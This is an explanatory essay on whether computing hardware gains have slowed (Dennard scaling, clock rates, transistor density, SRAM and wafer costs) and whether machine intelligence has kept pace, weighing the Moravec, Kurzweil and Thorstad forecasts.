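# Have gains in computing performance slowed, and has machine intelligence kept pace with hardware?

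## Why would faster computers mean more intelligent ones?

The power of computer hardware has grown exponentially for more than half a century, multiplying by a roughly constant factor every few years. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) inferred that machine intelligence would grow with it, and some expected machines to overtake humans and then widen their lead at an increasing rate. Sceptics reply that hardware progress has slowed, and that even its fastest decades produced only modest gains in what computers can do. The evidence comes from fields as varied as transistor physics, chess ratings and language model testing, and part of the disagreement arises because people use one word for several quantities.

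### Transistors, operations and Moore's law

A transistor is an electronic switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many transistors on one piece of silicon and does arithmetic by switching them on and off. "Compute" means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the rate per second. Because the numbers are so large, people compare them by orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, published in 2020 by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives two examples. A processor that cost about $10,000 performed up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4×10<sup>17</sup>, a difference of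 more than three orders of magnitude.

Moore's law, the best-known regularity in hardware, began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) pointed out that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until the chip becomes so complex that too many copies come out faulty. In 1965, the number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from five data points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the law's origins.

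Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mainly from leaving less of the chip's surface unused. Designers had nearly exhausted such improvements, and Moore thought they could add another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

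That revised figure is now called Moore's law. It is an observation about an industry, not a law of physics, and Wikipedia's *Moore's law* notes that it has partly fulfilled itself because chipmakers have used it to set their targets. The "18 months" often quoted instead comes from David House, an Intel executive who was forecasting chip performance. He combined the growth in the number of transistors with the gains from Dennard scaling, a rule about the power that shrinking transistors use.

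### Four kinds of growth

The argument depends on the exact meaning of "exponential", which is often used loosely to mean "fast". Every quantity in the table below starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years, and they differ only after that.

| Growth | Rule | Time to reach 4 | Time to reach 8 | Time to reach 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Each added unit takes twice as long as the last | 14 years | 254 years | about 10<sup>308</sup> years |
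| Linear | Adds one unit every two years | 6 years | 14 years | 2,046 years |
| Exponential | Doubles every two years | 4 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 3 years | 3.5 years | just under 4 years |

The hyperbolic curve has no value at year four, because it goes to infinity there.

Whether growth accelerates depends on how one measures its rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes relative growth, the percentage change, from absolute growth, the difference in amount. A rise from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as a rise from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as a rise from 2 to 3. Exponential growth has a constant relative rate and a rising absolute rate, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. Hyperbolic growth accelerates on both measures. Linear growth has a constant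 absolute rate, so it slows in relative terms.

Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year. Forecasters of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, mostly have hyperbolic growth in mind. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

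A curve that fits past data may still stop fitting soon after. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's curve

The roboticist Hans Moravec connected hardware with intelligence by comparing computers with the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers thought they understood. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reasoned that the human retina performs about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of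 instructions per second). Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. Extrapolating from the falling price of computing, he forecast that home computers would have this much power before 2030.

Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing progress to slow computers. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper computers. When their computers improved in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. On this view, every skill requires a minimum amount of computing power. Moravec compared progress to a flood that had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and reached the foothills of chess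 and theorem proving. He predicted that it would cover the peaks of hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century.

This was a minority opinion when Moravec formed it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The memoir also shows how uncertain Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power were. In the 1970s he put it at 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Scaling up from the retina, he got 10<sup>13</sup> in the mid-1980s by number of neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> in the 1990s by volume.

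The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a more general theory to support the same inference. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that each generation of a technology provides the tools for making the next. In his model, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate increases too. Kurzweil thought this had happened. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected any single technology to slow down eventually, and Moore's law to end by 2019, but he thought another technology would then take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

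Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2×10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

Both dates are now close enough to check. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4×10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought 1.4×10<sup>15</sup>. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of binary digits in each number, so that chips working at different precision can be compared. Dividing by the 16 or 8 bits typical of AI work gives roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for $1,000.

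Hardware thus reached Moravec's figure about four years before his deadline. The match is loose, because the estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets and leaves out the rest of the computer, and because a buyer cannot get $1,000 worth of a chip that costs tens of thousands. Still, the forecast did well for an extrapolation over almost thirty years, and better than Moravec's later correction. Grace (2015) reports that in 2009 he thought price declines had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

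At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought between a hundredth and a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. At the 49 percent annual growth that Epoch AI measures, it would not buy the full amount until the late 2030s. The growth rate has not risen as Kurzweil expected in 2001, when he drew a curve that bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the curve "an absolutely straight line" and gave a latest value of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, which is also about 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000. He kept his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, but he now spoke of needing about a trillion calculations per second, one 20,000th of the number in his essay.

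So the hardware forecasts did moderately well to well, but it is much less certain whether the brain figures mean anything. The retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Open Philanthropy notes that neural networks which imitate its output more fully use perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, as much for the retina alone as Moravec allowed for nearly the whole brain. Open Philanthropy's preferred range for the brain, based on a count of the signals that pass between neurons, is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which is so wide that a forecast could hardly miss it by much.

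A computer that could in principle do what a brain does still has to be programmed or trained to do it. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and Moravec expected programs to learn most of their content from examples. Learning also takes computing power, because a developer has to run a system an enormous number of times to train it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself. The price of a machine that could run a mind is therefore a poor guide to the cost of producing that mind, which is Open Philanthropy's main objection to the older kind of forecast.

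### Two doubts that are easy to run together

Sceptics of the inference from hardware to intelligence claim that hardware gains have slowed, and that performance grows more slowly than hardware, so even uninterrupted progress in chips would bring proportionally smaller improvements. Either claim could be true without the other. Chips might keep doubling in power on schedule while each doubling added only a little skill. If chips stalled but extra compute still raised performance in proportion, a developer could simply buy more chips.

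The second claim usually takes the form of logarithmic returns: each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount of performance. If C is compute and P is performance, then

P = a + b log<sub>10</sub> C,

where a and b are constants. Suppose C doubles every two years. It then gains about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and P rises by 0.15b every year. Exponential growth has gone in and linear growth has come out. If the doubling time stretches to four years, P still rises in a straight line, at half the slope. If it keeps on stretching, the line bends and flattens, which is why the two claims together are more damaging than either alone.

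Moravec's own examples from robot vision roughly follow this pattern, with each new skill needing ten times as much computing power as the one before. He estimated that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 to follow a patch of grey, 100 to follow a road, 1,000 to get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 to find objects in clutter. He took the list as grounds for confidence because the tenfold increases in computing power were arriving on time. A sceptic can take it as a sign that each further skill will need another tenfold increase. Which reading is right depends partly on how big an advance each skill is over the last, which the list doesn't measure.

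Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion on the grounds that Moore's law is ending and that exponential growth in computer capacities "has led at best to linear growth in performance".

### One chip, one dollar, all the chips

To test the claim that hardware has slowed, one must first decide which hardware quantity to measure. The economist Robin Hanson raised this point early, in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked whether AI progress was supposed to follow the median researcher's computer or the largest computer available to any researcher. If it followed the median, he observed, one could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

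Gains in computing can be measured in at least three ways. One is the performance of a single chip. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016. Another is price-performance, or how much performance a dollar buys after inflation. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

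The third quantity is the total compute AI developers use, which can rise even if chips stop improving, because companies can buy more of them. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Training compute, the amount used to produce a single model, draws on this total and grows at its own rate.

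Growth rates in computing differ widely by measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter by 2.5 a year since 2024, and the training compute of leading language models by 5 a year since 2020. Over five years, such rates would multiply these quantities by about 7, 100 and 3,000. Writers may therefore disagree about whether hardware progress is sluggish or explosive while all reading their figures correctly. During the thirty years that AI programs spent at 1 MIPS, a dollar bought ever more computing, but the typical AI program got almost none of the increase. Since 2020, the computing used to train leading models has grown far more than falling prices alone could explain.

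## Why did processor speeds level off around 2005?

The slowdown is easiest to see in the speed of a single processor. A processor has a clock, an electrical pulse that sets the pace at which its transistors switch, and for decades each new generation ran at a higher clock rate than the last. *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2012), the field's standard textbook, lists 5 million cycles per second (5 MHz) for a leading machine of 1978, 150 MHz for one of 1992 and 3,200 MHz (3.2 GHz) for one of 2003. By 2010 the figure had risen only to 3.3 GHz. If it had kept growing at the 1992 to 2003 rate, it would have reached about 22 GHz.

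Until around 2005, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and reduced the power it needed, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. That pattern then ended, although transistors kept shrinking.

### Why smaller transistors used to stay cool

In a processor's transistors, a voltage on a terminal called the gate lets current flow through a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the two. Commercial channels in the early 1970s were about 5 micrometres long, and engineers who shortened the channel alone got a transistor that switched on at too low a voltage. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) avoided this by dividing the voltages and every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor k. They also multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. Electric field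 strength is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor works like a scale model of the large one. The transistors they built with k = 5 closely matched the electrical behaviour of the larger ones after rescaling.

Capacitance, which determines how much charge has to move each time a transistor switches, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by a factor of k<sup>2</sup> and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. Current also falls by k. A transistor's switching time is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it also falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as often. Its power is voltage times current, which falls by k<sup>2</sup>. But k<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so power per unit of area stays constant. Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits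 on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

Each generation of chips typically shrank a transistor's length and width by a factor of about 1.4, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). About twice as many transistors then fit on the same area, and each ran 1.4 times as fast, so the chip could do about 2.8 times as much work for the same power.

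The computer architect Michael Taylor works through the same case without the falling voltage. In Taylor (2012), *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, the calculation starts from the power that a transistor uses in switching, which is proportional to

P = C × V<sup>2</sup> × f,

where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is the switching frequency.

| Change in one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays the same |
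|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Power per unit of area | no change | × 2 |

At constant voltage, a chip that uses all its transistors at full speed needs twice as much power with each generation, and 32 times as much after five. Keeping the clock rate fixed slows this growth, but power per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation.

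### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when its gate voltage reaches a minimum called the threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through, because electrons vary in thermal energy and a few have enough to cross the barrier. Their number rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1-volt drop in the threshold. Thresholds used to be around 0.8 volts, where leakage hardly mattered. Halving the threshold to 0.4 volts multiplies leakage by about 10,000, and every transistor on the chip leaks, even when idle.

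Shrinking transistors doesn't change this, because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature, not size. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour "does not scale as desired", though they worried about it mainly for memory chips. According to Taylor, each tenfold cut in leakage requires at least 0.06 volts more threshold voltage. He thinks new materials and transistor shapes bring a one-time improvement but leave that limit in place. Refrigerating the chip would lower the limit, but it usually isn't worth it.

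Designers also cannot keep lowering the supply voltage while leaving the threshold voltage alone, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the old trend ended abruptly. From the mid-1990s, the supply voltage of microprocessors fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, reaching 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre (nm) process node (a generation of chip manufacturing). After that node, voltage fell slowly or not at all. The same rule would have required about a third of a volt at 32 nm.

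Current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a post on the software researcher's blog The Shape of Code, explains that current passes straight through this layer when it is less than about seven atoms thick. Chipmakers dealt with this second leak in 2007 by making the layer from a compound such as hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking, but they found no comparable remedy for the threshold voltage.

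By the early 2000s, chips were already close to the limit for air cooling, which is about 130 watts according to the National Research Council. Designers had been raising clock rates faster than Dennard's rules allowed. Horowitz and colleagues found that frequency roughly doubled with each generation, though faster transistors accounted for a factor of only 1.4. Most of the rest came from pipelining, which divides the processing of an instruction into short stages so that the clock can run faster. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold even while voltages were falling.

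This approach increased power use more than speed. The National Research Council reports that, after allowing for better transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its earlier i486 and used 23 times as much power. Some of the growth in speed before 2005 therefore came from using up spare cooling capacity, which the industry could do only once. Growth in clock rates would probably have slowed somewhat even if voltages had kept falling.

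### Intel's cancelled chips and the move to several cores

Intel changed course in May 2004, when it abandoned two processors under development, Tejas and Jayhawk. The company had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times article quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said in the same newspaper that "classical scaling is dead", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

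By Taylor's count, the Pentium III had 12 pipeline stages, the first Pentium 4 had 20 and a later version had 31, and Tejas was to have many more. Roddy Urquhart, of the processor company Codasip, recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* that Intel was aiming for 5 or 7 GHz and gave up because of heat. IT World Canada reported that an Intel spokesman denied at the time that engineering difficulties were the reason and said chips with two processors made more business sense. The two accounts are easy to reconcile, since a processor that needs too much power is also a poor product.

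Intel brought its two-processor chips forward by 12 to 18 months, and its rivals were making the same change. Each processor on such a chip is called a core. One reason for the change was that a bigger core uses extra transistors inefficiently. According to an Intel rule of thumb that the National Research Council cites, doubling a core's transistors raises its performance by only about 50 percent. Two cores can do twice the work of one if the work can be split between them. They can also match the total output of a single fast core while running more slowly, which takes less energy per operation.

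Adding cores did not remove the limit on power, however. Taylor gives the example of a 65 nm chip with four cores at 1.8 GHz. Two generations later, at 32 nm, the same area has room for 16 cores with transistors fast enough for 3.6 GHz. Under Dennard scaling, the new chip could have run all 16 at that speed and done eight times as much work. Because voltage no longer falls, the same power budget can run only four cores at 3.6 GHz, eight at 1.8 GHz or all 16 at 0.9 GHz, each of which only doubles the work done by the original chip.

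The first two choices leave part of the chip switched off. Engineers call this part "dark silicon". In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer architect defines it as the fraction of a chip that has to stay off because of limits on power. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues estimated how large this fraction would become by combining data on more than 150 existing processors with the industry's forecasts for transistors. They projected that 21 percent of a chip would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. They also projected that, over five generations, to 2024, programs that divide well among cores would become 7.9 times as fast on average, compared with 32 times if speed doubled in each generation.

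These were projections from a model, and other engineers disputed the remedy they implied. In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued that running all the cores more slowly is better than turning some of them off. That would avoid dark silicon, but the chip would still do less than it could with all its transistors at full speed. Taylor points out that silicon that is dark most of the time can still be useful. A designer can fill it with specialized circuits, each 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose core, and turn on only those a program needs.

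### Single-processor performance since 1978

Clock rate is an imperfect measure of speed, because a processor can also get more done in each cycle. Hennessy and Patterson therefore track performance on SPEC, a standard collection of test programs. The first three rates in the table are theirs, and the last two extend the record to the late 2010s.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
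| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| After 2015 | 3% | 23 years |

Over 17 years, growth of 52 percent a year multiplies performance by about 1,200, while growth of 3 percent a year adds only 65 percent. Even the 22 percent figure may overstate how much individual cores improved. From 2007 the fastest results came from software that automatically spread the test programs over several cores, which, Hennessy and Patterson caution, made the speed of a single core harder to gauge.

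General-purpose processors were still on this plateau at the start of 2026. The sceptics are plainly right that progress in this kind of hardware has slowed, and the slowdown is severe. How much it matters for machine intelligence depends on whether AI programs need a faster core or can use more cores instead.

### Which programs can use more cores

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a program can gain from additional cores. Suppose that a fraction s of its running time goes on steps that have to happen one after another, and that the rest divides perfectly among n cores. The program then runs faster by a factor of

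1 / (s + (1 − s) / n).

A program that takes 100 seconds on one core might spend 10 of them on steps that can't be split among cores. On 64 cores, the other 90 seconds shrink to 1.4, so the program finishes in 11.4 seconds, not quite nine times as fast. A single core 64 times as fast would finish in 1.6 seconds. No number of cores would get the time below 10 seconds. Real programs speed up less than this, because cores also have to wait for one another and exchange data.

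Before 2005, a programmer with a slow program could wait for a faster processor. After that, the programmer had to rewrite the program to run on many cores at once, which is hard for some programs and impossible for others.

Neural networks, the basis of current AI, lose the least from this change. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each entry in the resulting table is a sum of products that doesn't depend on any other entry. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices gives a million entries, so in principle a million simple circuits could each compute one at the same time. Google's first chip for neural networks, in use since 2015, does 65,536 multiplications in every clock cycle. Such a chip is fast because it has many circuits, so it doesn't need a very fast clock.

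Some steps in training or running a neural network still have to wait for others. Each layer needs the output of the one before, a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and thousands of chips training the same model have to exchange results. But these steps are a small enough share of the arithmetic that adding hardware has remained worthwhile long after most other programs stop benefiting.

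Parallel hardware avoids the limit on clock rates but is still limited by power. Under Dennard scaling, each generation cut the energy of a switching operation by a factor of about 2.8. At constant voltage the factor is only 1.4, so developers who want more computing than that allows need either a more energy-efficient design or more electricity.

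## Is the number of transistors per chip still doubling every two years?

Transistors kept shrinking after their voltages stopped falling, so Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended. Whether it still holds depends on the measure. Chipmakers can still double the number of transistors in a package every two years by joining several pieces of silicon. The number per square millimetre has doubled only about every four years since 2018, and the latest generation fell short of even that pace. The number of transistors a dollar buys has probably stopped rising.

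### Thorstad's 114 billion transistors

Thorstad regards Moore's law as finished or nearly so, yet the figures he gives for its whole course fit it almost perfectly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. That is 25 doublings in 50 years. (He uses the figures for a separate argument, about whether computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.)

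The chip with 114 billion transistors is the M1 Ultra, a processor for desktop computers. According to Apple (2022), it consists of two M1 Max chips joined by an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries more than 10,000 signals between them. Software treats the pair as one chip, but the factory makes two separate pieces of silicon, or dies, with about 57 billion transistors each. Counting transistors per die removes one doubling and leaves 24 in 50 years, or one every 2.1 years.

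This correction is small, and neither count is a good measure of the current pace, because the last few years barely affect a 50-year average. If progress had stopped in 2018, the average would still have been one doubling every 2.2 years. A better measure is the M3 Ultra, a later chip of the same design, which Apple (2025) announced three years after the M1 Ultra. It also joins two dies and has 184 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many. At that rate, a doubling takes more than four years. Apple chooses the size of its chips for commercial reasons, so one product line is weak evidence, but the density figures from chip factories give a similar result.

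### Density by process node

The number in a process node's name, such as "3 nm", no longer measures any part of the transistor. Intel's 18A node is nominally 1.8 nm and N2, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, is nominally 2 nm, but 18A appears to fit fewer transistors in the same area. The analysis firm TechInsights estimates about 238 million per square millimetre for 18A and about 313 million for N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. These estimates are for the most compact logic circuits, which do the calculating. Real chips also contain memory and analogue circuits, and All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes that density figures depend strongly on the assumed mix.

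Comparing each TSMC node with the one before avoids some of this difficulty. For its newer nodes, the company gives the density of a mixed chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| TSMC node | Volume production | Gain in logic density | Gain in density of a mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
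| N5 (5 nm) | 2020 | 1.8 times N7 | no figure |
| N3 (3 nm) | 2022 | 1.6 times N5 | about 1.25 times N5 |
| N2 (2 nm) | end of 2025 | no figure | over 1.15 times N3 |
| A14 (1.4 nm) | 2028, planned | 1.23 times N2 | 1.2 times N2 |

The mixed figure for N3 is calculated from the other numbers. Suppose logic takes up half the old chip and becomes 1.6 times as dense, memory takes up 30 percent and becomes 1.05 times as dense, and the analogue part takes up the other 20 percent and doesn't shrink. The new chip then needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.3/1.05 + 0.2 of the old area, or about 0.8.

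TSMC began volume production at 7 nm (N7) in 2018. Over the next three steps, to N2, density rose by a factor of about 3.3 (1.8 × 1.6 × 1.15). Doubling every two years would have raised it by a factor of more than 11. The gain for logic alone was probably somewhat larger, because the 1.15 is a minimum for a chip that mixes logic with other circuits, but still far too small to close the gap. The shortfall was already visible at 3 nm, which TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* describes as arriving late and missing the usual doubling even for logic.

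New process generations also arrive less often. Chipmakers once developed a new process every 18 to 24 months but now take 24 to 36, according to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025). TSMC took two years to move from 7 nm to 5 nm, two more to reach 3 nm, and three to reach 2 nm. It plans to reach A14 almost three years after that.

The number of node names is growing faster than this, because TSMC now sells several versions of each generation. It plans to offer a new node every year to makers of phones and other consumer devices, and every two years to makers of AI chips. Some of these nodes differ very little, so counting names would make progress seem to be speeding up. TSMC (2026) promises that A13, due in 2029, will take up 6 percent less area than A14, and that N2U, due in 2028, will raise logic density by 2 to 3 percent over an earlier version of N2.

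### Memory that has almost stopped shrinking

Much of the shortfall comes from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor chip that holds data the logic circuits will need soon. At TSMC's 5 nm node, the cell that stores one bit took up 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell was the same size in N3E, one version of the 3 nm node. The other version, which WikiChip Fuse expected few products to use, had a cell of 0.0199 square micrometres, only 5 percent smaller. At 2 nm the cell is again 0.021 square micrometres, according to TSMC's research page *Memory*.

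The 2 nm node still fits about 10 percent more memory into the same area, 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, because TSMC's engineers saved space around the cells. Memory cells share wires called bitlines, which connect them to the circuits that read and write the data. As LaPedus explains, the new transistors differ more in current between on and off, so 512 cells can share a bitline instead of 256, and the surrounding circuits take up a smaller share of the area. Intel's densest 18A cell also measures 0.021 square micrometres.

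WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect with an imaginary chip of 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in memory. At 5 nm the chip covers 56 square millimetres, and memory takes up 22.5 percent of that. At 3 nm only the logic shrinks, so the chip covers 44 square millimetres and memory takes up nearly 30 percent. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't improve limits the total gain. Even if later nodes shrank the logic to nothing, the memory would still need 12.6 square millimetres, so the chip could be at most 3.5 times as dense as at 3 nm.

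That limit assumes that memory density stays the same, but TSMC's targets for A14 suggest some recovery. TSMC aims to make logic 1.23 times as dense and a mixed chip 1.2 times as dense, which would require the memory and analogue parts together to become about 1.17 times as dense. Further ahead, the Belgian research institute Imec has presented a design for a node beyond 2 nm that would hold about twice as much memory per square millimetre as the chips of 2022.

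### What a transistor costs

Moore's 1965 argument was about the cost per component, and by that standard the law may have ended earlier. Engineers commonly say the cost per transistor stopped falling steadily at the 28 nm node, around 2011. The claim is hard for outsiders to check because TSMC negotiates its prices privately, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible.

Factories make many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. The cost of a transistor is roughly the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. When density doubled with each node, a wafer could cost 50 percent more and each transistor would still be 25 percent cheaper. If density rises by 15 percent, transistors become more expensive when the wafer price rises by more than 15 percent, unless a larger share of the chips work.

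Wafers have become much harder to make. The most advanced chips may need 1,000 or more process steps, according to LaPedus, and 2 nm transistors cost more to make than the previous type. A headline in TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* (July 2026) puts TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona at $100 billion, with at least four 2 nm factories. That is at most $25 billion per factory, and less if the money also pays for other buildings.

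Cost already affects which technology chipmakers use. A new type of lithography machine, High-NA, can print finer patterns on silicon. Intel intends to use it for production from 2027 or 2028, while TSMC plans to do without it through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Tom's Hardware that the company could still get improvements from its current machines and called High-NA "very, very expensive".

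Prices are now rising as well. In June 2026, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) reported increases of 5 to 10 percent on nodes that account for 74 percent of TSMC's wafer business. According to TechSpot, which cites Nikkei Asia, the increases take effect at the start of 2027, and customers who order more than they had forecast may pay another 10 to 15 percent. TSMC expects its A16 node, due in volume in 2027, to be 7 to 10 percent denser than the version of N2 on which it builds, a gain that a 10 percent price rise would cancel.

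### Scarcity is not a physical limit

These price rises are weak evidence that transistors have become more expensive to make, because demand from AI companies exceeds what the factories can produce. TSMC may also charge up to 10 percent more for wafers at 28 nm and other old nodes, where chips have become no harder to make. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expects N2 to be more profitable than N3, according to TrendForce (2025), so part of the price of N2 is a higher profit margin.

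TechSpot reports that by 2026 Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had raised memory prices fivefold since 2025 because they could not meet demand from AI companies. This has made phones, PCs and game consoles more expensive. The shortage is in flash storage and DRAM, the separate chips that serve as a computer's main memory, so it is unrelated to the size of SRAM cells. Production costs do not rise fivefold in a year or so. A dollar buys far less memory in 2026 than it did in 2024, but this does not mean that memory technology has gone backwards.

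New factories can end a shortage, though slowly. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has five 2 nm factories starting up in 2026, its fastest expansion so far. TechSpot cites experts who expect tight supply until at least 2028, and some memory companies expect DRAM to stay scarce into the next decade. Density figures are better evidence of a technical slowdown than the shortage is, because the SRAM cell stopped shrinking in 2022, before the shortage, and more factories won't make it smaller.

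### Eighteen times as much research

Each doubling has also taken more research than the last. The best-known measurement is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who defined research productivity as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the effective number of researchers. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of college-educated workers. This number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35 percent a year, which with continuous compounding is a doubling every two years, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

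How far productivity fell depends on which research spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, productivity fell by a factor of 8. When they included only Intel and AMD, it fell by a factor of 352, but that figure is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. All six of their measures show a large decline.

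The study assumes that chips improved steadily, so it cannot show that their improvement slowed. According to the blog Nintil, the economists took the optimistic view of progress and calculated what that progress required. Thorstad cites the result alongside forecasts that Moore's law is ending. But an 18-fold fall in productivity is compatible with the law holding throughout, and his own transistor counts suggest that it roughly did.

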